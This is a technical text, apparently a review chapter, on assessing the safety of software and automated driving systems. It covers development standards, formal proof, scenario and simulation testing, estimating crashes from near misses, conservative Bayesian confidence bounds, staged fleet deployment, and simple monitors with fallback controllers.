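The figure of 10⁻¹⁰ also holds only if both channels are working at the start of every hour. If failures are found only at inspections 1,000 hours apart, each channel has a 1 per cent chance of having failed by the next inspection. The chance that both have failed is then 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁷ per hour on average, even if the failures have no shared cause.

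Software is a further problem because analysts often have no defensible failure rate for it. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) gives an example in which a program and a mechanical part back each other up, while a third component can cause the accident alone. The mechanical part has a failure rate of 10⁻² and the third component 10⁻⁵. If analysts give the software an implausibly low rate, such as 10⁻³¹, the third component appears to carry all the risk. If they give it a rate of 10⁻², the program and its backup fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times that of the third component. An unrealistic failure rate for software can therefore lead a team to spend money on the wrong part.

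### Development standards

Many industries judge software by how its developers worked. A hazard analysis determines how serious a failure would be, and a standard then sets how strict the development process must be. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a target range for failures of the safety function.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Probability of failure on demand |
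|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

Aviation uses DO-178C, whose strictest level, A, applies to software that could cause a catastrophic failure. The standard attaches no failure rate to its levels, but regulators expect catastrophic failures of aircraft systems to be rarer than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and they accept Level A as sufficient for the software. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) matches the aviation levels to failure rates, which range from 10⁻³ per hour where little is at risk to 10⁻⁹ per hour for the most critical systems.

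To comply with safety standards, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, review one another's work and measure how much of the code the tests reach. Assessors then audit the records. This is good evidence that people did the work, but only indirect evidence about the finished program. *The Use of Formal Methods*, a textbook chapter, explains that standards concentrate on the process partly because nobody can assess software risk statistically at the levels safe operation requires.

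Nobody has shown that following these standards yields the associated failure rates. Graydon and Holloway's *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a NASA Langley paper, notes that software in industries such as aviation has a good safety record, but that little is known about whether the standards "work". Cautious designs, redundant hardware, experienced engineers and pilots who recover from faults could also explain much of the record.

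A direct experiment would have to compare the failure rates of software from stricter and looser processes, and at rates this low it would be limited by the zero-failure bound. Counting the faults that remain in code from each process would be easier, but a fault count does not give a failure rate. The IBM records that Littlewood cites show that faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures.

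*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) examines what the extra work at stricter levels achieves. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for Level A, 69 for Level B, 62 for Level C and 26 for Level D. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, although it applies to failures that regulators want to be about a hundred times rarer. Level A also requires independent checks on more of the objectives, so the count understates the difference. The extra work might make failures rarer by removing faults, or it might leave the software much the same and give assessors more confidence that it contains no dangerous fault.

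The second reading seems easier to defend. Another independent review that finds no faults doesn't change the program, but it is a reason to trust the program more. An assessor can use that confidence in a safety case, but should not infer a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ directly from the level.

### Formal proof

A formal proof can cover every input to a program, not just the ones tested. Engineers write a specification in mathematical logic and prove that a mathematical description of the program satisfies it, usually with software that checks each step. In 2009 the developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, completed such a proof for its 8,700 lines of C code. The proof applied to the running system only if the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code were also correct.

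Consider a controller that has to stop a car before it reaches a stationary obstacle. With the half-second reaction time and the wet-road braking rate of 4 metres per second squared from the pedestrian example, the car needs a distance of

s(v) = 0.5v + v² / (2 × 4)

The engineers would prove by induction that the distance to the obstacle is never less than s(v). They would first show that this holds when the obstacle comes into view. They would then show that if it holds at one control cycle and the controller follows its rule, it holds at the next. It therefore holds at every cycle, so the car always stops in time.

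The proof's logic is sound, but it doesn't apply to a road where the car can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, because one of its premises is false there. At 40 mph the car would need 89 metres to stop instead of 49. At the 49-metre mark, where the car should have stopped according to the proof, it would still be moving at about 28 mph.

A similar gap between specification and world contributed to an accident at Warsaw on 14 September 1993, when a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway in a crosswind. The aircraft's software was designed to prevent reverse thrust and ground spoilers, panels that reduce lift, from being used in flight. It allowed reverse thrust only when both main landing gears were compressed, and deployed the spoilers only when both gears were compressed or the wheels were spinning fast. The aircraft touched down on one side first and its wheels slid over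 the water, so neither system worked for about the first nine seconds on the runway. The aircraft overran the runway and two people died, although a proof that the software matched its specification would have succeeded.

For a small enough program, testers can try every possible input and get the same coverage as a proof. Ashmore's team built a test environment that ran 320 cases a second on each processor core. At that rate, a 32-core machine could test a memoryless program that takes three 8-bit integers and three on-off flags on all 2²⁷ (about 134 million) possible inputs in under four hours. The tests also need the correct answer for every input, which the team got from an executable version of the formal specification. Ashmore notes that the method does not detect an incorrect requirement, and that the test hardware has to behave like the hardware in service.

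Driverless cars contain parts for which nobody can write a complete specification. Engineers can state mathematically when a car should brake for an object 50 metres ahead, but they have no formal definition of a pedestrian in terms of camera pixels. They can therefore prove properties of the controller, but they can't prove that the perception software will find every person, so they rely mostly on tests for perception.

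### Scenario tests and simulation

A scenario describes a traffic situation, such as a car cutting in, with speeds and distances that a tester can vary. Developers take scenarios from crash records, ordinary driving and expert knowledge, then run the ADS through them in simulation, on a track or on the road. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) explains how to turn the results into an estimate of risk. For each scenario, the tester multiplies how often it occurs by the chance of a crash and by the expected harm, then adds up the products across the ODD.

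Driving records can supply the frequencies, and simulation can supply the crash probabilities and the harm. The sum leaves out any scenario missing from the database, and Op den Camp and de Gelder call the number of possible scenarios virtually infinite. They propose linking databases across organisations and countries, and measuring how well a selection of scenarios covers a given ODD.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware, an open-source ADS, on 14 driving skills in simulation. The skills cover crash types that made up 63.3 per cent of all reported crashes in the surrounding Michigan county in 2021. That share describes human drivers' crashes, so it excludes failures peculiar to an ADS. Autoware passed six of the 14 skills. It hit pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk in 79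 per cent of 33 test cases.

A pass needs more interpretation than a failure like that. For cars cutting in, the researchers used 11,701 recorded manoeuvres to select 36 test cases, with more in the dangerous range, and Autoware avoided a collision in all 36. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends such results to untested cases by assuming that an ADS that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. The harder the case, the more similar the others must be for this assumption to apply. In the cut-in scenario, the researchers set the probability of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero.

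Their own results give reason to doubt that value. In another part of the study, Autoware tried to steer around a car entering a roundabout and then froze. This happened only when the two vehicles were in one particular relative position, so a small change led to a very different result. The developers fixed the bug after the researchers reported it. Testers can look for such sudden changes by running random cases between the ones an ADS has already passed.

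Simulation makes it cheap to run more cases, but its results are only as good as the simulator. The European Commission's 2022 regulation sets out how a manufacturer has to establish a simulator's credibility:

- Verification checks that the code solves its own equations correctly, without significant numerical error.
- Sensitivity analysis finds the inputs that affect the results most.
- Validation compares simulated results with real measurements, such as detection rates or the moment of braking.
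- Uncertainty characterisation estimates the errors in the data and the models and carries them through to the result, so that the manufacturer can add a safety margin.

In the pedestrian example, suppose simulated detection distances were up to 6 metres longer than those measured on the track. The company could then require the simulated car to detect a pedestrian at 56 metres instead of 50. The manufacturer does this work itself and documents it in a "simulation handbook". The approval authority has to assess the documents and may run its own physical tests.

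The regulation requires enough validation scenarios to show that the simulator will perform the same way in other scenarios. A company can test this by using the simulator to predict the results of new track runs before carrying them out. But a simulator is most useful for situations too dangerous or rare to stage, where the company has no real results to compare with the simulator's.

### From near misses to crashes

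Near misses are far more common than crashes, so a tester can record many of them in a short time. One measure of a near miss is the time to collision, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their present course and speed. It is zero in a crash. Counting the encounters below 1.5 seconds does not by itself give the probability of a crash, as *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with the far ends of distributions, can be used to estimate that probability from near misses.

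The analyst chooses a threshold, such as 1.5 seconds, and looks at how far each near miss goes below it. If the threshold is extreme enough, these amounts approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. The chance that a near miss goes at least y seconds below the threshold is then

P(Y > y) = (1 + ξy / σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape of the tail. Setting y to 1.5 gives the probability that a near miss becomes a crash. Multiplying that probability by the number of near misses per year gives the annual crash frequency.

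The estimated crash probability can be very sensitive to ξ. With σ = 0.4, about one near miss in 250 ends in a crash if ξ = −0.15, but only one in 65,536 does if ξ = −0.25. If ξ is below about −0.27, the formula gives a crash probability of zero. The data lie above zero seconds, so the analyst has to assume that the fitted curve keeps its shape down to the point of collision.

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, checked predictions of this kind against real crashes at five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds. For each junction they simulated an hour of traffic five times, using a machine-learning model trained on more than 1,000 hours of recorded driving from 19 countries. They applied extreme value theory to the simulated near misses and compared the results with police-recorded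 collisions between vehicles from 2021 to 2023.

Fitting each simulated hour separately and averaging the results gave five predictions, all within the 95 per cent intervals around the real crash frequencies. At the junction with the most crashes, the prediction was 4.25 a year, while the police had recorded 2.67. Pooling the five hours before fitting left only three of the five predictions within the intervals. A traditional rule-based traffic model, which had not been calibrated to the junctions, gave only zeros or invalid results.

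This validation is weak because it rests on only 17 recorded crashes in three years. The intervals are so wide that a guess of 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would also have fallen within all five. A guess of one a year would have had a smaller average error than the model, 0.53 crashes against 0.61. The fits were also unstable. At one junction, ξ ranged from −0.42 to −0.04 across the five simulated hours. The study does show that the learned traffic model is much better suited to this than the uncalibrated rule-based one.

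It also shows why an analyst should not simply count simulated crashes. In five hours, the learned model produced one crash at one junction, which scales up to 1,752 a year, and 27 at another, which scales up to 47,304. It produced none at the remaining junctions. The model had learned from recordings with many near misses and almost no crashes, so it could imitate only the near misses realistically.

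Road data on a much larger scale support the link between near misses and crashes, but not a fixed ratio between them. In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) compared hard braking, recorded through Google's Android Auto, with police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Roads with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, even after adjustment for factors such as road type and ramps. The coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the logarithms are natural, ten times as much hard braking goes with about 70 per cent more crashes in Virginia but only about 5 per cent more in California. The braking data were also recent, while the crash data covered ten years.

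A ratio that varies this much between two American states is unlikely to carry over from human drivers to an ADS. An ADS may brake hard as a precaution, which would add near misses without adding risk. It may also fail to detect a pedestrian at all, in which case there is no evasive braking to record before the impact.

### Simulating danger more often than it occurs

Importance sampling estimates a rare event's probability by simulating dangerous cases more often than they occur and reducing their weight in the result. Suppose that at one junction in 100,000 a driver runs a red light in front of the ADS. In ordinary simulation almost every run would be uneventful. The tester instead puts a red-light runner in one run out of ten and gives any resulting crash a weight of 10⁻⁵ / 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁴. If 10,000 runs produce 50 such crashes, the estimated probability per junction is

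50 × 10⁻⁴ / 10,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁷

Ordinary simulation would need about 100 million runs to produce the same number of crashes. The method gives an unbiased estimate of risk in the simulated world, but if drivers in the real city run red lights three times as often as in the simulation, the true risk from red-light running is three times the estimate.

The Michigan study's simulator applies this idea at every time step of a drive. It selects the nearby vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more frequent. A drive's weight is the product, over all its time steps, of each action's natural probability divided by its raised probability. After about 3,500 laps of a simulated test town, Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware crashed 3.01 × 10⁻³ times per mile, or once every 332 miles. Human drivers in Michigan crash about 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ times per mile, a thousand times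 less often.

Liu and colleagues checked the simulator by running simulated human drivers on the same streets. These drivers crashed 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ times per mile, within 3 per cent of the real rate. Because the researchers had tuned the drivers' error rates to match real crash statistics, this agreement is weaker evidence that the simulator is accurate than it would otherwise be. Predicting another town's crash rate without further tuning would be a stronger test.

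The estimate for Autoware also leaves out perception errors, because the researchers gave the software the exact positions of all other road users. And a system that crashes every 332 miles hardly needs importance sampling, since a few thousand miles of ordinary simulation would be enough to estimate its crash rate. The method is more useful for a system about as safe as a human driver, but it depends on knowing which situations to make more frequent. The simulator chooses them using a model of human driving in place of the ADS. A situation that people handle easily but the ADS handles badly would therefore appear only about as often as in ordinary traffic, and could easily be absent from 3,500 laps.

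### Hazards that nobody has listed

An assessor cannot check a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁹ from the number alone, but can test, and sometimes refute, the assumptions in the engineering evidence behind it.

| Evidence | Assumption that carries the weight | One way to examine it |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Failures are independent, apart from the listed common causes | Look for shared parts, software and maintenance |
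| Development standard | The required work makes dangerous faults unlikely | Search finished code for faults that the process should have caught |
| Formal proof | The specification fits the real task and surroundings | Measure its physical premises, such as braking on ice |
| Scenario tests | The scenarios cover the ODD, and similar cases have similar results | Run random cases between those already passed |
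| Simulation | The simulator stays accurate outside the validated cases | Predict new track results in advance |
| Near misses | The fitted curve keeps its shape up to a collision | Compare predictions with recorded crashes |
| Importance sampling | Dangerous acts have the right natural frequencies | Measure them in traffic data not used for tuning |

None of this evidence covers hazards that the engineers never thought of, but they can at least use driving records to estimate how often new ones are still appearing. In 1953 the British statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. By this method, new kinds of dangerous situation will appear at a rate roughly equal to the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the distance driven.

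Suppose a fleet has driven a million miles and recorded 60 kinds of dangerous situation, 12 of them only once. Engineers should expect about 12 new kinds in the next million miles. At 20 miles per hour, that is about one every 4,200 hours. To stay within the EU's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, at most about one in 2,400 of these new situations could be fatal, even if the known hazards added no risk. Engineers cannot tell from the mileage whether the true proportion is that low. The estimate of 12 is too low if the cars' sensors miss some situations, or if engineers file a new kind under an existing heading.

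## Combining engineering confidence with failure-free operation

Bayesian inference can combine engineering evidence with a record of failure-free operation. The assessor states a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates that reflects everything known before the test, and updates it with the test results.

The licensing of Sizewell B showed the need for a method of this kind. Its software-based protection system was originally required to have a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) recalls that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. The requirement became 10⁻³, partly because assessors could claim greater reliability for a simpler hardware backup system. At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that anyone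 reasonably confident of 10⁻⁴ could treat 10⁻³ as true.

Bishop and colleagues worked out when such reasoning is justified. Suppose an assessor has confidence 1 − x that the probability of failure is at most y. In the worst case, the remaining probability x belongs to a system that fails every time. The chance that the next demand fails is then

x + y − xy

To bring this down to 10⁻³ with y = 10⁻⁴, the assessor needs 99.91 per cent confidence in the stronger claim. Few people could justify that much confidence from engineering evidence alone, but even a short failure-free record helps a lot.

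### Why an ordinary prior is hard to defend

A full prior assigns a probability to every range of failure rates, however small. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, doubt that experts can supply such a prior. Weather forecasters and bookmakers learn to judge probabilities well because they soon find out whether they were right, but an expert in critical software sees few products and rarely learns their true failure rates.

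Assessors often choose a mathematically convenient curve instead. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, object that the curve adds unjustified assumptions. Data with many failures would outweigh those assumptions, but when there are few or no failures, the result depends heavily on them.

An assessor with no prior view, like the one in Littlewood and Strigini's argument, would use a uniform prior. After n successes in a row, the expected probability of failure is 1/(n + 2), or about 10⁻⁴ when n = 10,000. This prior gives no weight to the possibility that the system has no fault at all. If the assessor instead gives that possibility a probability of 50 per cent and spreads the other half uniformly, the same 10,000 successes bring the expected probability of failure down to about 10⁻⁸.

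That prior implied that a faulty system would fail on half of all demands. Such a system would fail almost at once, so a few successes rule out most of the faulty cases and leave the fault-free one. Strigini and Povyakalo call this apparent caution deceptive. With the same 50 per cent confidence, the least favourable prior gives a figure about 2,800 times higher.

### The least favourable prior

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only beliefs they can defend. The method then finds, among all the priors that fit those beliefs, the one that gives the worst result. In the simplest version, the assessor states only θ, the probability that the system has no relevant fault.

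Suppose that the remaining probability, 1 − θ, belongs to a system that fails with probability q on each demand. A fault-free system always passes n demands, and a faulty one passes them with probability (1 − q)^n. By Bayes' rule, the probability of failure on the next demand is

(1 − θ) q (1 − q)^n / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^n]

If q is large, the faulty system would almost certainly have failed during the test, and if q is tiny, the fault hardly matters. The worst value lies in between, near 1/n, where a fault has a fair chance of going undetected in the test and still causes failures fairly often.

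For a long test, (1 − q)^n is close to e^(−nq). Writing x for nq and setting the derivative to zero gives

(x − 1) e^x = (1 − θ) / θ

and the largest expected probability of failure is (x − 1)/n. With θ = 0.9 the right-hand side is 1/9 and x is 1.039. After 10,000 failure-free demands the bound is therefore about 3.9 × 10⁻⁶. With θ = 0.5, x is 1.278 and the bound is 2.8 × 10⁻⁵.

A more complicated prior can't give a worse answer. If M is the maximum, the numerator is at most M times the denominator for every q. Spreading the remaining probability over many values of q replaces both with averages, and the inequality still holds. The bound therefore applies whatever the assessor believes about faulty systems, even if the assessor doesn't expect them to fail about once in 10,000 demands.

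| Prior probability of no fault, θ | Bound after 10,000 failure-free demands | Failure-free demands needed for a bound of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 million |
| 0.5 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 280,000 |
| 0.9 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 39,000 |
| 0.99 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 3,700 |

When θ is high, the bound is roughly 0.37(1 − θ)/n, so reducing the doubt from 10 per cent to 1 per cent lowers it as much as running ten times as many tests. When θ = 0, the fraction reduces to q, which can take any value below 1, so no amount of testing produces a useful bound.

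These figures are averages over the assessor's uncertainty, so they are not directly comparable with the classical 95 per cent limit of 3/n. The worst q also depends on the quantity being estimated, so an assessor who wants the chance of surviving the next 1,000 demands has to find the worst case for that separately.

Some assessors will not estimate the probability that a system is fault-free but will state their confidence that its failure probability is below a bound y. Bishop and colleagues take 99 per cent confidence in a bound of 0.0005 as an example. The worst-case expected probability of failure is then 0.0105 before testing, 0.00057 after 50 successful tests and 0.000504 after 1,000. It never falls below 0.0005, because the least favourable prior assigns the whole 99 per cent to a failure probability of exactly 0.0005.

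Belief in fault-freeness removes this floor. With 90 per cent confidence in the same claim, 1,000 successes give a bound of 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ if none of that confidence is in fault-freeness, and 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ if all of it is. Bishop and colleagues think experts would find it easier to argue that a very simple system has no faults than that a complex system has faults that rarely cause failures.

### What a prior does to the mileage

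Kalra and Paddock assumed no prior knowledge about the cars when they arrived at 275 million miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues let the assessor state a confidence θ that the cars meet an engineering goal, set as a fatality rate well below the required one. Their method also works when the record includes a few failures. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) report in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* that 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95 per cent confidence that the cars meet the requirement, if the assessor is already 90 per cent confident that they are a hundred times safer than required.

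A short calculation reproduces the saving. The least favourable prior puts the other 10 per cent of the probability just on the wrong side of the requirement, so the prior odds that the car meets the requirement are 9 to 1. A car that just misses the requirement has about a 47 per cent chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, while a far safer car almost always does so. Such a record therefore roughly doubles the odds to about 19 to 1, which is equivalent to the required 95 per cent confidence.

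The same calculation gives 144 million miles for a prior confidence of 80 per cent. For 50 per cent it gives 273 million, which is almost no reduction. An assessor who starts with 95 per cent confidence needs no driving. Most of the reduction in mileage therefore comes from the engineering judgement, and a regulator who accepts 69 million miles has to examine that judgement closely. Waymo would need about four months at its recent pace to drive 69 million miles with one unchanged release.

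### Growing a fleet in stages

A regulator can approve a limited period of operation without first settling whether a system is safe enough for its whole life. Strigini and Povyakalo calculate the chance of getting through such a period without failure, given a probability θ that the system is fault-free. If a fleet has run for a year without failure, the chance of another failure-free year is, even in the worst case, above 80 per cent when θ is 0.5 and above 95 per cent when θ is 0.9. However long the period, the chance never falls below θ, because a fault-free system never fails.

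Bloomfield and Rushby's *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) gives the rule of thumb that a system that has run for n hours without failure will probably run for another 10n, given 95 per cent prior confidence that it has no critical fault. In the worst case, the chance of those further 10n hours being failure-free is about 96 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an assessor with no prior view would put the same chance at 1 in 11.

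Engineers can use this to expand operation step by step, which Bishop and colleagues call bootstrapping. Their confidence horizon is the amount of further operation for which the chance of no accident stays above a chosen level. For 95 per cent confidence, the horizon depends on θ as follows.

| Prior probability of no fault, θ | Horizon, as a multiple of past failure-free operation |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.2 |
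| 0.82 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 5 |
| 0.93 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 100 |

In one example, a company runs five vehicles at a restricted site for two years without an accident. With θ = 0.92, those 120 vehicle-months support another 600. Five vehicles would take ten years to operate for that long, but if the company adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet reaches 600 vehicle-months in about ten months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the shortest horizon is 15.4 months. A slower expansion gives the regulator more calendar time to respond to problems.

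Each approval allows up to a 5 per cent chance of a design-related accident before the fleet reaches its horizon. However many approvals follow, the chance of such an accident ever happening is at most 8 per cent on the assessor's figures, because it requires a fault.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* applies similar reasoning to airliners. A type might make 10⁸ flights or more in service, but only 1,000 during flight testing. Those 1,000 could support a first stage of about 10,000 more, enough for 14 aircraft flying four times a day for six months. If every stage succeeds and the next is ten times the total so far, the type passes 10⁸ flights in five stages. With θ = 0.9, each stage carries a worst-case risk of about 7 per cent that a design fault causes a catastrophic failure somewhere in the fleet, which seems far too high for passenger flights. With θ = 0.99, the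 risk per stage falls to about 0.7 per cent.

The first stage rests almost entirely on engineering confidence. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider an assessor who has 99 per cent confidence in a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ and is sure that it is no worse than 10⁻³. The expected probability of failure on the first demand could be as high as

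0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

That is 10,000 times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 per cent doubt. Strengthening the main claim to 10⁻¹² would make no practical difference at this stage.

*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) points out that evidence for a weaker backup claim helps more. Suppose θ is 0.9 and separate evidence shows that even a faulty system would fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The bound before any operation is then 10⁻⁴ instead of 0.1. Without the backup claim, the operator would need nearly 400 failure-free demands to reach 10⁻⁴. The advantage disappears after about 1,000 demands, because by then the record itself makes a failure rate worse than one in 1,000 implausible.

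Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, want risk assessments to state doubt about safety claims openly. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose approved safety claim proved wrong in operation.

### Where the prior confidence comes from

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources for θ. One is the record of similar products from the same organisation. If 20 earlier products were all found to be free of dangerous faults, the 95 per cent lower confidence limit on the proportion of fault-free products is 86 per cent. Supporting θ = 0.99 this way would take about 300 such products, so the number of earlier products limits what can be shown, just as the number of operating hours does.

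The other source is knowledge of how many faults a verification method catches. If a program of this kind usually has three dangerous faults before verification, and the method catches 97 per cent of them, 0.09 faults remain on average. If faults arise independently, the chance that none remains is about 91 per cent.

Both calculations require knowing which past products were fault-free, which nobody can know for certain. Strigini and Povyakalo propose treating a product with a long clean history as having a very small failure probability instead of zero. They also acknowledge that general evidence about how well development methods work is not widely available. Their approach suits organisations that keep good internal records, but few outsiders could check the resulting θ.

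A "relevant fault" is anything in the software that would violate the safety requirements in use, including an error in the specification like the one that contributed to the Warsaw accident. Even a formal proof therefore cannot raise θ to 1.

### When conditions change or something fails

The formula treats past demands as a fair sample of future ones. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that an assessor can drop the assumption that tests are independent, but summer tests still don't provide evidence about winter driving. If θ = 0.9, a fault appears only in snow and all 10,000 demands came in summer, the bound for driving in snow remains 0.1 rather than falling to 3.9 × 10⁻⁶.

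Failure-free operation in one context can support confidence in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which adverse scenarios make up 14 per cent of the old context and 9 per cent of the new one. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new context and none in the old, the assessor's confidence that the system meets the required failure rate is 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old context raises it to about 0.899, where it levels off. This limit depends partly on how sure the assessor is that the change did no harm. A software update raises the same issue. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, combine claims of improvement with statistical evidence, so that a developer need not discard the old record entirely.

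A single failure has a more drastic effect, because it reduces the probability of fault-freeness to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as realistic, since an operator would normally withdraw the system and look for the fault. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that confidence can grow again after failures if the assessor stated beforehand their beliefs about several ranges of failure probability.

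Withdrawal after one accident would be the wrong rule for a large car fleet. If the acceptable rate is one accident in 100 million kilometres, a fleet with exactly that rate has about a 10 per cent chance of an accident in its first 10 million kilometres. Bishop and colleagues therefore recommend their method only for the early deployment of cars on public roads.

### Can a learned system be fault-free?

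Machine learning makes a high θ hard to defend. Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to have substantial confidence that a car for general use on public roads has no dangerous fault. Zhao and colleagues set a lower limit on the fatality rate, such as 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because a tyre or engine can always fail.

An assessor can instead claim that the failure rate is below some very small value. Bishop and colleagues consider an assessor who is 80 per cent confident that the rate is at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and who requires a 90 per cent chance of no accident in each test period. Past accident-free driving then supports about three times as much further driving. If one test car completes a month without an accident, three cars can run the next month, and if they also have no accidents, nine can run the month after. If each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, this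 factor of three is approximately right for about the first million kilometres. Beyond that, the claimed accident rate begins to add noticeably to the risk.

Developers can also try to place the confidence in a monitor, a separate component that watches the main system and can stop the car. A monitor that brakes when lidar detects a fixed obstacle is simple enough in principle for engineers to verify thoroughly, and at a mine or factory it might plausibly have no dangerous fault. On public roads, a monitor would have to recognise much more complicated dangers without stopping the car needlessly. Retraining the main system also changes which failures the monitor has to catch, so a monitor's good record with one version may not carry over to the next.

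## How a simple fallback reduces what must be proved about a complex system

Engineers do not have to prove that a complex system almost never fails dangerously if they can add a simpler monitor that detects danger and a simpler fallback that then takes over. The complex system may fail fairly often, provided that the monitor and the fallback nearly always work when it does.

A nuclear reactor's ordinary controls keep its power steady and do many other jobs. A separate protection system measures quantities such as temperature, pressure and coolant flow. If one of them passes a set limit, the protection system drops the control rods to stop the chain reaction. It only has to detect that the reactor has left its normal range, without diagnosing the cause. This is a much smaller task than running the plant, so engineers can analyse and test the protection system more thoroughly than the controls.

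The Simplex architecture applies this idea to software that controls a machine. Two controllers run side by side. The high-performance controller may use methods that are hard to verify, such as neural networks, while engineers build the high-assurance controller conservatively and verify it. A decision module normally passes on the high-performance controller's commands, but switches to the high-assurance controller when the machine comes too close to danger. *Certified Control* (2021) describes the high-assurance controller and the decision module as a small trusted base, meaning that the safety argument depends on them and not on the high-performance controller. Such designs belong to a field called run-time assurance.

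The trusted base also includes whatever the safety controller and the switch need to run. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects a machine only against faults in the complex controller. If the operating system crashes and stops the safety controller or the switch, the machine loses that protection.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

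*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it meets every safety limit, and recoverable if the backup controller can keep the machine within those limits from then on. A car travelling at 40 mph ten metres from a wall is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but the state is not recoverable because the car can no longer brake in time. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup controller while the state is still recoverable, with a margin for what could change before its next check.

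In the braking example, the car needs 49 metres to stop from 40 mph on a wet road, including half a second to react. Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second and a faulty main controller could accelerate the car at 3 metres per second squared. Before the next check, the car could travel 1.8 metres and gain enough speed to add 1.5 metres to its stopping distance. The monitor therefore has to trigger braking about 52 metres from the obstacle. If it didn't trigger braking at 50 metres, the next check could find the car 48.2 metres away and needing 50.5 metres to stop.

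The recoverable states are much harder to work out for an aircraft or a robot arm. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) compares several methods. Engineers can calculate a fixed ellipsoid of recoverable states in advance, so each check takes little computation. For nonlinear systems, the ellipsoid leaves out many recoverable states, so the fallback often takes over earlier than necessary. Other designs do the calculation while the machine is running, and some use a stored safe manoeuvre if the calculation takes too long.

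In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) object that existing methods for designing backup controllers set no deadline for correcting the machine's course and do not try to maximize the safe operating region. A larger region can reduce unnecessary switches to the backup. Another way to reduce them is to send information from the safe controller to the complex one, as in the Neural Simplex design. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends this cooperation to perception. Such links can make the system more useful, but engineers then have to show that a fault cannot spread along them.

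### Adding up the harm

A monitored system can cause harm in three ways. The monitor can miss a dangerous failure, the fallback can fail after the monitor has detected one, or a false trigger can cause a fallback that does harm itself. The total is

harm rate = F × [m + (1 − m) × b] + T × h

Here F is the rate of dangerous failures in the main system, m is the probability that the monitor misses one, and b is the probability that the fallback fails after the monitor detects a failure. T is the rate of false triggers, and h is the expected harm from each unnecessary fallback. The formula counts one harm for every dangerous failure that the monitor and fallback do not stop.

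Suppose that the main system fails dangerously 10⁻³ times per hour and that m and b are both 10⁻³. False triggers occur 10⁻² times per hour, and each causes 10⁻⁵ harms on average. The two terms are

10⁻³ × (10⁻³ + 0.999 × 10⁻³) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

10⁻² × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

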